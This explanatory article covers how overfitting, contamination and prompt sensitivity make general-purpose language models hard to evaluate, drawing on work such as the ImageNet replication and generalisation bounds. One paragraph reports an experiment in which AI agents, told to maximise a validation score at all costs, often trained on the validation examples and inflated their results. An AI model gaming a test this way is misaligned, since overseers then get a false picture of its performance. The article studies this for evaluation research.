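# Why overfitting is hard to test for in general-purpose language models

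## What is overfitting, and how is it measured when there is one task?

A statistical model is overfitted when it fits its training data in ways that do not hold on new data, so its measured performance overstates how well it will do elsewhere. For example, a curve with enough free parameters can pass through every point on a chart and still predict the next point badly. In machine learning, the usual safeguard is to test the model on examples that were not used in training. This works well for a model with one task, but it is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, because developers seldom disclose the training data and users can ask for anything.

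A spam filter is one of the simplest models with a single task. Its developer collects a few thousand emails, labels each one as spam or ordinary mail, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the filter's internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers mostly agree with the labels. The filter learns some real patterns, such as that spam mentions prizes more often than ordinary mail does, but it also learns coincidences in the collection. If eleven spam messages happen to contain the word "Thursday" and no ordinary message does, the procedure will make "Thursday" count against an email. That raises the filter's score on the collection but doesn't help it classify new emails.

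### Measuring the gap

To measure overfitting, the developer first has to say what counts as new data. The target distribution is the population of inputs, with their frequencies, on which the model ought to perform well: here, all the mail that will reach the filter's users, in the proportions in which it arrives. Write f for the filter, x for an email, y for its correct label, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Three quantities then matter, and Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a textbook of machine learning, define them in this way:

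- training error = (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), the average over the n training emails
- expected error = E[loss(f(X), Y)], the average over emails drawn from the target distribution
- generalisation gap = expected error − training error

The developer cannot compute the expected error directly, because nobody has all the future mail. Before training, the developer therefore sets aside part of the labelled collection to stand in for new data. The filter's average error on this held-out set, or test set, is an estimate of the expected error.

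Suppose the filter classifies 97% of its training emails correctly and 82% of 400 held-out ones, an estimated gap of 15 percentage points. The training score is an exact count, but the held-out score has sampling error. Each held-out email behaves like a toss of a weighted coin, so the standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400), or about 1.9 points, and a 95% interval extends about 3.8 points either side of the held-out score. The filter's accuracy on new mail is probably between 78% and 86%, and the gap between 11 and 19 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many held-out emails.

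The training score alone is little evidence of how well a model will do on new data, because a useful model and a worthless one can both score perfectly. Hardt and Recht describe a neural network with about 1.6 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 small pictures of CIFAR-10, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) that asks for one of ten labels per picture. The network labelled every training picture correctly and 86% to 89% of the test pictures, depending on the training recipe. When experimenters replaced the training labels with random ones, a standard network could still fit them all, but its test accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide either. Larger modern networks often generalise better, which fits poorly with the older textbook account that a model starts to do worse on new data when it grows too complex.

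The calculation for the spam filter makes three assumptions. First, the held-out emails are independent draws. If one spam campaign supplied 200 near-identical messages, the 400 emails carry much less information than 400 separate ones, and the true margin is wider than 3.8 points. Second, the emails come from the target distribution. A filter's accuracy on one company's mail from March is weak evidence of its accuracy on the public's mail in December. Third, nothing about the test set has influenced the filter, a condition that practitioners routinely break.

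### Using the same test set again

A developer who sees 82%, changes a setting, tests again and keeps the better version is using the test set to help choose the model. Even though no test email has entered the training data, the choice favours whichever version happened to do better on those 400 emails, and the effect builds up over many rounds. This is called adaptive overfitting.

Hardt and Recht use a deliberately naive procedure to show how much reusing a test set can inflate a score. A developer scores k classifiers that answer yes or no at random, discards those that get half or fewer of the test items right, and combines the rest by majority vote. Each remaining classifier did slightly better than chance on these particular items, and the vote combines these small advantages into a larger one. With 400 random classifiers and 400 test items, the combined classifier would score roughly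 70% on the test, although its accuracy on new items is exactly 50%. The inflation grows at least like √(k/n) for a test set of n items. If the developer had fixed all k classifiers before looking at any score, the largest gap between test score and true accuracy would have grown only like √(log k / n), which is far slower. Comparing many models therefore causes limited overfitting as long as earlier scores do not influence later models.

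Competition organisers have long known about this. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, scores entries on one part of the test data for a public leaderboard and holds back another part for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) reports that contestants complained on Kaggle's forums about inflated public scores. It proposes a leaderboard that releases a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by some margin, which limits how much anyone can learn about the test items.

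### The ImageNet replication

The best-known attempt to find out whether researchers overfit their shared test sets in practice concerns ImageNet, a collection of photographs that drove progress in image recognition during the 2010s. Its standard task is to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt pointed out in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that researchers had by then reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 test images.

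Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by repeating the process used to create the original. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the image-hosting site the original team had used, and only included uploads from a similar period. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, saw grids of 48 images and picked those that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it was its selection frequency. The researchers then drew ten images per category, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test set.

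Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, chance explains about one point of the drop. The rest could come from adaptive overfitting to the old images, or from a difference between the two sets that the researchers had failed to remove.

The order of the models helps to separate these explanations. Later models followed more years of tuning against the old test set, so if tuning had produced their gains, they should have lost the most on fresh images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each additional point on the old test went with about 1.1 points on the new one. The gains were real, which is strong evidence against the idea that the field had been fitting the test. Some overfitting is still possible, because Recht and colleagues noted that reuse might have caused a similar drop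 for all models, which would leave the ranking intact.

Most of the drop can now be explained by how the new images were selected. Recht and colleagues had already found that average accuracy moved by about 14 points when they changed only how strictly they selected images by the workers' votes. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then showed that the matching step had let in harder images. Selection frequencies based on ten votes are noisy, and the Flickr pool contained many poor images, so a high frequency was more often too high by chance for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet image. With 40 fresh votes per image, the average selection frequency was 85% for the old images and 81% for the new. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, about 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. Any uniform loss from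 test-set reuse probably lies within that remainder.

In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues also found little substantial overfitting when they compared public and final results in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. This may be partly because competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so choosing among them exploits the test set's peculiarities less than choosing among the random classifiers does.

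A newer experiment comes close to the test that Recht and colleagues did not have, one on fresh data drawn at random from the same source as the old data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had AI agents train models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only their scores on the validation set (the data used for choosing between models), and these stayed close to the scores on a separate set that the agents never saw. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 recorded checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The researchers designed this second condition to make cheating easy, and some tasks had smaller validation sets or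 wrong labels, so the count doesn't measure how often cheating happens in ordinary work. Still, agents could exploit the validation examples far more than they could exploit hundreds of scores.

### How a language model is made

Language models may have seen the test items during training because of how developers build them. Developers first gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. Training raises the probability that the network assigns to the token that actually comes next. Because that token is already in the text, nobody has to label the data. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024), Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. This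 stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and with rewards for good behaviour, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Test questions and their answers can enter the training data at either stage.

### Overfitting, memorisation and contamination

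Discussions of language models often conflate overfitting, memorisation and contamination. Overfitting concerns the difference between a model's performance on the data it was fitted to and its performance on new data. Memorisation means that the model retains information about particular training examples beyond the general patterns they share with others. Contamination means that information about test items or their answers reached the model by a route other than the ability being tested. Copied test questions are the most obvious case, but *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, cites experiments in which masked or altered copies raised scores almost as much as clean data of the same kind.

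Overfitting, memorisation and contamination can each occur without the other two. The spam filter that penalises "Thursday" is overfitted, but it need not have memorised any single email, and no test item has leaked. A language model that can recite a famous poem has memorised it, but if the poem is on no test and the model handles unfamiliar text as well as before, there is no contamination or overfitting. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala et al., 2022) found that larger models can memorise more of their data before signs of overfitting appear.

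Contamination without the others is the least intuitive case, and Bordt and colleagues produced it by training small language models from scratch on text that included questions from seven benchmarks. Some of the contaminated models overfit severely. One with 774 million parameters correctly answered 49% of comparable questions left out of its training, 65% of those inserted four times, and 96% of those inserted 144 times. But the advantage shrank as the amount of other text grew. In a model with 124 million parameters and a long training run, questions inserted twelve times had no detectable advantage over questions never inserted. When all the insertions came early in the run, enough further training eliminated the benefit of even 144 repetitions.

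A model can also retain something from its training data without being able to repeat it. In *No Memorization, No Detection*, Sela (2026) further trained a small model on school mathematics problems, each included ten times, using a method that adjusts only about 0.2% of the parameters. The model picked up the style of the solutions but gave a different answer each time Sela sampled one, so a detector that looks for near-identical repeated answers did no better than chance. A detector based on the probability the model assigned to each problem's text was right 78% of the time. Sela calls this contamination without memorisation, which is accurate if memorisation means reproducing an answer word for word, but on the wider definition used here, the model had memorised a little.

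## Why does that measurement not carry over to a general-purpose model?

The spam filter's developer could estimate a generalisation gap because the target distribution was clear, the training set was known, and the held-out emails had played no part in building the filter. A general-purpose language model doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. Its developer offers it for any request people can put into words, trains it on a large and usually undisclosed part of the web, and reports scores on tests that may have influenced the training.

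### There is no agreed target distribution

Suppose users send a model only two types of prompt, and it answers 90% of type A and 30% of type B correctly. The only available benchmark consists of type A prompts, so the benchmark score is 90%. If 80% of users' prompts are type A, the model's true score across all of them is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78%, and the benchmark overstates it by 12 points. If only 30% are type A, the true score is 48% and the gap is 42 points. For a share w of type A prompts, the gap is 60 × (1 − w) points, so it ranges from 0 to 60 and has no single value until someone specifies w.

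The weights can also decide which of two models is better. Add a second model that gets 75% on type A and 60% on type B:

| Share of type A prompts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the benchmark) | 90% | 75% |
| 80% | 78% | 72% |
| 30% | 48% | 64.5% |

The second model is better whenever fewer than two-thirds of the prompts are type A, even though it scores 15 points lower on the benchmark.

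This can happen even if the first model hasn't memorised anything. It may do just as well on new type A prompts but be bad at type B. A high benchmark score and disappointed users are therefore not enough to tell whether the model has overfitted the benchmark or the users want something the benchmark doesn't test.

Real prompts don't come in two types, and there is no standard list of types. A developer's logs show what people asked of one product in one period, which may be a poor guide to what a hospital or a games studio will ask. The same request can also be worded in many ways. Even knowing how often each type of prompt occurs would not be enough, because some errors do more harm than others. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff: 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying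 irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom needs 99% or more. Because the two tasks need such different accuracy, an average over both has no clear meaning.

A prompt may also fail to determine the right answer, whereas each email in the spam collection had one correct label. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale. If the underlying severity runs continuously from 0 to 1, every severity between 0.30 and 0.40 produces the same report. A model that sees only the report can do no better than guess the middle of the interval, and more training data will not remove the remaining error. The paper's general theorem is that some error is unavoidable whenever the possible tasks differ in more ways than the prompt can convey. In practice a model can often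 ask a follow-up question, which makes the limit less severe than the example suggests, but a model can still lose points this way without having overfitted. To prove anything about average performance, Mguni and colleagues also have to assume a probability distribution over tasks, which nobody has for real users.

### The training set is unknown, and it is not a list of tasks

Outsiders cannot measure the gap without the training data, because they need it to compute the training score. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies Pythia, a family of models whose training text and intermediate versions are public.

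Disclosing the training data would help, but it would not make training accuracy as easy to calculate as it is for the spam filter. The spam filter's training set is a list of labelled emails, so its training accuracy is the share of those emails it classifies correctly. A base model's training text is a stream of tokens. It includes contracts followed by summaries and exam questions followed by worked answers, but nobody has marked these passages as examples of a task. The developer can compute how well the model predicts the tokens. To compute its training accuracy at summarising contracts, the developer would first have to decide which passages count, and whether to include an article that explains how to summarise a contract. Post-training data look more like a list of tasks, but they cover only some of what users ask for.

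The position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) likewise argues that generative models break traditional benchmarking in ways that go beyond uncertainty about the training data. It calls for a broader conception of generalisation.

### New data are hard to keep independent

An evaluator who takes test questions from the web may pick ones the model has already seen. Text written after the training cutoff (the date of the newest training data) avoids that problem, but it differs from older text in topic and style, so a lower score could come from that difference. Even the careful ImageNet replication ended up with harder pictures. A developer can also leave a whole kind of task out of post-training and then test the model on it, but removing every example of that task from a web-sized collection of text is much harder.

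Benchmarks also influence models through selection. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) describe language models as the product of a "dual optimization", in which training adjusts each model's parameters, and researchers and companies then keep the models that do best on benchmarks and build the next ones from them. Chemla and Nefdt estimate that the field has tried millions of models in this way.

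Selecting models by score alone is probably the smaller part of the problem. By the √(log k / n) rule for models fixed in advance, choosing the best of a million models on a benchmark with 10,000 independent questions would inflate the chosen model's score by only about 3 points. Adaptive choices can inflate scores more in theory, but the experiments on ImageNet, Kaggle and AI agents found little of this inflation. Chemla and Nefdt also point out that developers fine-tune models to pass particular benchmarks, which can raise a score by far more than 3 points.

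The 10,000 questions may not be independent either. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites evidence that models' results on different prompts from one benchmark are often strongly correlated, partly because the prompts have similar meanings. Such correlation makes the usual margin of error too small, as with the near-identical spam messages.

### Loss on held-out text

The measurement does carry over to next-token prediction, at least for the developer. The training set is the collected text, the target distribution is the source the developer drew it from, and documents left out of training can serve as new data.

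The usual measure is log loss. If a model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is log₂(1/p) bits: 1 bit for a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so guessing at random would cost 15.62 bits per token. Finzi and colleagues divide the loss on new text into three parts:

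loss on new text = irreducible error + approximation gap + generalisation gap

The irreducible error comes from the randomness of text, since even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which of two synonyms an author will choose. The approximation gap is the further loss on the training text because the model has not fitted it perfectly. The generalisation gap is the additional loss on new text. When a model is trained on its data only once or a few times, this gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two, so by this measure large language models barely overfit.

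Theorists have tried to explain why the gap is so small by proving upper limits on it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from a standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2m]

- h is the trained model, and m is the number of training documents, drawn independently.
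- Δ is the width of the range of possible losses. Log loss has no upper limit, so the researchers mix a little random guessing into the model's predictions to create one.
- P(h) is a weight given to h before anyone sees the data. The weights of all possible models add up to at most 1.
- δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails.

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. It implies that, for a single model chosen in advance, the training loss falls more than ε below the expected loss with probability at most exp(−2mε²/Δ²). But training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all possible models at once. The proof therefore divides the permitted failure probability δ among them, giving each model h the share δ × P(h). Setting exp(−2mε²/Δ²) equal to that share and solving for ε gives the square-root term. With k equally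 weighted models, log(1/P(h)) is log k, which explains the slow growth in the earlier rule for comparing many models on one test set.

For language models, the weight P(h) comes from compression. If a model fits into a file of C bits, log(1/P(h)) is at most C log 2 + 2 log C. A small file cannot store much of the training text, so if the model predicts that text well, it must have learned patterns in it. With ten million documents, the square-root term is about 0.19Δ for a model that compresses to one million bits, or 125 kilobytes. At 100 million bits it is 1.9Δ, which exceeds the whole range of possible losses, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it guarantees nothing better than random guessing.

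Lotfi and colleagues trained a heavily compressed version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and obtained an upper bound of 12.12 bits per token on its loss, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary version had a loss of only 4.35 bits on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76, which is worse than guessing, so the method gave no useful guarantee for the better model.

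Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained much better bounds by counting tokens instead of documents, which makes m far larger. For LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters, compressed to about two bits per parameter, the bound was 4.28 bits per token, against 14.97 for random guessing. The bound can use the model's loss on another large collection of text, so they did not need to know Meta's training data. The result also reflects more than word frequencies, since their bound for GPT-2 was about 7.6 bits, while their best bound for simple statistics of which tokens follow which was 10.5.

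However, the guarantee covers only what would happen if the next token were drawn afresh at each point in the collection, with all the preceding text kept the same. It does not cover new contexts, and nearly every user's prompt is one.

Later work has improved the theory without removing this kind of restriction. Finzi and colleagues bound the same quantity more tightly and find that the bound improves as models and their training data grow together. In a case they call typical, it allows a gap of about 2.6 bits per token on top of a training loss of about 2.9. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the number of internal features a model uses, and reports a bound of 13.60 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, compared with 17.97 for guessing. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer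 and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) proposes a statistical model of how text arises and derives bounds for text of that kind.

### Why a bound on next-word loss says little about tasks

The loss is an average over all tokens, but only a tiny share of them determine whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a million is the final result of a calculation. A model whose loss was 10 bits higher on each of those tokens would get nearly all the results wrong, yet its average loss would rise by only 0.00001 bits, which is far too little for any existing bound to detect.

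Lotfi and colleagues found in 2024 that the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the base models. Meta's post-training for conversation had made the chat versions worse at predicting ordinary text, but this doesn't show that they were worse assistants. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same loss on held-out text can differ in how well they do on later tasks, and that larger models do better than smaller ones at equal loss.

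The 2024 study found some evidence to the contrary. Across versions of GPT-2 with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters, an estimate of the quantity in the study's bound had a 97.9% correlation with average accuracy on a set of tasks. But these are a few models from one family, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy among them. Held-out loss is useful for comparing similar models, but it doesn't show whether a particular model can do a given task, such as drafting a contract.

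### Can there be a test of general ability?

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure general ability. Their objection is about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has an arbitrary set of rooms and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors.

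Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a benchmark that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators collected 30 task proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing, awkward formats or a lack of room for improvement. ImageNet's categories came from an existing dictionary-like database, and 45% of the pictures in one version came from the United States, compared with about 1% from China. Neither benchmark's creators started with a theory of the general ability and chose tasks to represent it.

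A finite sample can represent a much larger population, so the museum comparison is slightly misleading. The 400 held-out emails could represent all future mail because they were drawn at random from a defined population. "Everything a language model might do" is not such a population, and a larger benchmark would not change that. Raji and colleagues recognise this when they say that the museum's problem is not a shortage of rooms.

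Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, accept claims about ability but make them relative to an evaluator. They borrow the idea from pseudorandomness in computer science. A coin toss is random enough for someone who only watches it, but not for someone with sensors and a computer fast enough to predict the result. In their definition, a capability is a probability distribution over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator puts questions to a black box, possibly choosing each question in light of earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects it as the genuine capability. The evaluator's power to tell the model from the real thing is

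| Pr(evaluator accepts the model) − Pr(evaluator accepts the genuine capability) |

and the model passes at level ε if this difference is no larger than ε. The full definition applies to a training method, which must produce passing models with high probability for every capability in a stated class, against evaluators that also learn from examples of the capability.

The definition gives very different results for the first model in the earlier example, depending on the evaluator. Assume that a model with the genuine capability always answers correctly. An evaluator who asks one type A question and accepts a correct answer will accept the first model 90% of the time, so the difference is 0.10. With one type B question, the difference is 0.70. With twenty type A questions that must all be answered correctly, it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88, if the errors are independent. A claim that a model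 can do something is therefore incomplete without a description of who checked and how. Murty and colleagues class a fixed dataset as a weak evaluator because a model that has learned shortcuts can pass it, and they argue that spending on evaluation should grow with spending on models.

This is a useful discipline, but it does not supply the missing target distribution, because someone still has to write down the distribution that defines each capability. Murty and colleagues also acknowledge that real use may not resemble any evaluator in the chosen class, and they leave open how many examples an evaluator needs.

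*LLMs as Function Approximators* (Schlangen, 2024) divides the problem into smaller ones. A prompt such as "translate English to French: sea otter" contains a task description and an input. If the description stays fixed and the input varies, the model behaves like a function from English phrases to French ones. Schlangen distinguishes this prompt-induced function from the intended function, the one the prompt's writer had in mind. An evaluator can compare the two with an ordinary test set and a scoring rule, just as for a model built only to translate.

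On this account, a general-purpose model is a way to obtain many specialised functions, each with its own error. Schlangen raises research questions about the whole collection: whether similar descriptions produce similar functions, whether the model does equally well on similar tasks, and whether a given function generalises or repeats something from the training data. Measuring one function's error on a test set does not answer these questions for the others.

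Chemla and Nefdt take the most sweeping position, denying that language models or humans are general learners at all. They write about what language models can teach us about how people acquire language, but their argument is also relevant to testing. Any set of examples is compatible with many rules, so a learner needs biases toward some rules to do more than repeat its data. Those biases will suit some problems better than others. Chemla and Nefdt also reject the idea that today's models are typical, off-the-shelf learners, because people have selected these models for their results.

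A third sense of "general" is that a model uses the same mechanism for every kind of task. Chemla and Nefdt reply that a large network could contain two separate smaller networks and a component that sends each input to the right one, and would still look from the outside like a single system with two abilities. They don't show that any particular model works this way. But the possibility means that we can't treat a model's success on task A as evidence of success on task B just because it does both. We would need data on how the two abilities vary together.

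### Testing a stated ability

Evaluators can still measure a model's performance on a task they define, even without a measure of the overall gap between training and test scores. If they specify the inputs, how often each kind occurs and what counts as a correct answer, the average score on a random sample estimates the model's score on that task. For example, a law firm that wants to use a model to summarise its contracts can test the model on a random sample of them. The firm would need a training score to compute the gap, but it can estimate how well the model will do on future contracts from the sample alone, without knowing the training set. The sampled contracts must be independent of the model's development, which is easier to arrange for private documents than for published ones.

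Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give an example of a guarantee for a stated task in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They post-trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, separately in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, using rewards from automatic checks of its answers. They then transferred what the model had learned into a very small change to its parameters. Because they could treat the original model as fixed, only this change counted towards the compressed size C in the bound. In each domain, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the final model's measured accuracy and at least 9 points above the base model's.

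These bounds concern whether answers are correct, rather than next-token loss. They hold only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Zhu and colleagues show that if the prompts come from another distribution, labelled examples from it are enough for a new bound, provided that those examples did not influence the model. The new bound has no penalty for the model's complexity, so it works for a model of any size. With 1,000 such examples and one answer to each, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at most about 4 percentage points below the observed accuracy. This is essentially the same calculation as for the spam filter.

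Most of the critics accept tests of this kind. Raji and colleagues recommend benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, advises evaluators to define what they want to measure and build a dataset that represents the task. Separate task scores can also support some broader conclusions. If one model beats another on every type of prompt, it has the higher average however the types are weighted. If each model does better on some types, as in the table above, users can apply their own weights.

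Such conclusions apply only to the types of prompt that someone has tested. A model that scores well on fifty tasks may still fail on another, so predicting how it will do on a new task requires evidence that its performance on the others carries over.

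## What difference does it make that users can type anything?

A law firm that tests a model on a random sample of its contracts has to write an instruction for the test, and it will probably write only one. The lawyers who later use the model will each prompt it in their own way. Some will ask for "a summary", some for "the main obligations on each side", and some will paste in the contract with no instruction.

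Users' prompts vary in three ways:

- The task is what the user wants done, such as counting an item in a list.
- The wording is how the user asks for it.
- The values are the particular contents, such as which list and which item.

Not knowing which tasks users will bring creates the weighting problem described earlier. Even when everyone agrees on the task, users can word it differently and include different values. A benchmark question normally has one wording and one set of values, so it samples only one of the ways to ask it and one of the sets of values it could contain. The spam filter didn't have the wording problem, because nobody has to ask it to classify an email.

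### What a single wording leaves out

Suppose the firm tests 400 contracts with one instruction and finds 82% of the summaries acceptable. The standard error is 1.9 points, as for the spam filter, but it covers only the choice of contracts. Accuracy may also vary between reasonable instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for such cases, which in its simplest form is

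variance of the score = A/N + B/V + C/(N × V)

- N is the number of items (here, contracts) and V is the number of wordings.
- A is the variance between items, and B is the variance between wordings.
- C is the variance that arises because some wordings suit some items better than others.

If accuracy varies between instructions with a standard deviation of 5 points, and we ignore the last term, the firm's standard error is √(1.9² + 5²), or about 5.35 points. Testing 1,600 contracts would only reduce it to about 5.1, because B/V does not shrink as N grows. Trying five instructions on the original 400 contracts would reduce it to about 2.9. With a single instruction, the firm can't estimate the 5-point standard deviation, so it can't report the right margin of error.

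The formula comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests and human raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes the theory as a way to study how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others the researcher would find equally acceptable. NIST, the US standards agency, applies similar reasoning to benchmark questions. Its *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

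Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that experimenters who take one answer per prompt may mistake some of this randomness for an effect of the prompt's wording.

### GPT-4 and the fixed-effect fallacy

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) tested how much small changes to a prompt affected GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used simple tasks with exact answers: counting how often an item appears in a list, finding the maximum or median of some numbers, sorting them, and multiplying. They drew new random values for each trial and ran 500 trials in most conditions, collecting about 37,000 responses.

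In the counting task, each list contained two words in random order, and GPT-4 had to count one of them. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They replaced "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra", made mangoes 70% of the list on average instead of 50%, or put the list before the question instead of after it. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows:

| List length | Original prompt | Rarer words | 70% mangoes | List before question |
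|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 70.2% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 61.2% | 53.6% | 31.8% | 88.6% |
| 20 | 48.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 7.4% | 19.0% | 43.6% |
| 40 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 17.6% | 21.0% |

For lists of 20, moving the list raised accuracy by 28 points, compared with a usual margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the two prompts had the same true accuracy, the probability of a difference this large would be about 10⁻¹⁹.

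An evaluator also couldn't correct for these changes by adding or subtracting a standard amount. Raising the share of mangoes made short lists harder and long lists easier. Attaching people's names to the numbers raised GPT-4's accuracy at finding the median of 21 numbers from 36% to 66%, but cut its accuracy at sorting them from 88% to 15%. GPT-4 correctly multiplied a four-digit number by a two-digit number 80% of the time with the factors in one order and 69% in the other.

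Ball and colleagues identify a "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", a term from a 1973 paper by the psychologist Herbert Clark. The fallacy is to generalise from a few words to all words of the same type, as if the choice of words made no difference. Suppose people spell nouns and verbs equally well. One experimenter picks a few of each at random, tests many people, and finds that they spell the nouns better. Another picks different words and finds the opposite. Both results may be statistically significant, and both may hold up when new participants are tested on the same words, because the nouns happened to be easier in the first experiment and the verbs in the second.

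Five hundred random lists of mangoes and peaches are a good sample of such lists, but they cover only one pair of words, one average mix of the two and one wording. So for a claim about counting in general, the usual margin of error is only a lower bound on the uncertainty.

These accuracy figures are not a guide to what current models can do. Ball and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 to work step by step, and they chose tasks that depend on every item of the input, which may be particularly hard for this type of network. Some of their changes may also have made the task itself harder. For example, a sorted list of names and prices takes longer to write than a sorted list of prices.

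Memorised test items probably don't explain the differences. Two words can form about a million different lists of 20, and GPT-4 received new random lists in each condition. It may have had more practice with some wordings than with others, but testing this would have required knowing its training data.

### Do newer models still depend on wording?

Models from 2025 still answer some questions differently when the prompt is worded or typed differently, although their average scores often change less than their answers to individual questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered benchmark prompts in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged, and tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average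 of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively.

These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical typo, since they describe the worst change in each group. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, and it might do better with more. But the paraphrases may be easier to follow than real users' rewordings, because another language model wrote them and may have standardised the language.

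Small changes in average scores can hide many changes in individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks, with random sampling turned off. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly. Scoring each question by its most common result across the wordings (correct, wrong or no answer) gave 38.4%. Yet for 14% of the questions, that result differed from the result on the original wording. Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which did not affect accuracy.

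Faghih and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent and that letting models reason at length also helped, but neither eliminated the inconsistency. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also finds that larger models are less sensitive to prompts, and that sensitivity falls with further training on examples and with worked examples in the prompt.

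Studies disagree on whether wording changes the ranking of models. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing lowers most models' scores but largely preserves their order, whereas Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases. Models with close scores can swap places after very small changes, so a changed ranking doesn't necessarily mean a large change in accuracy.

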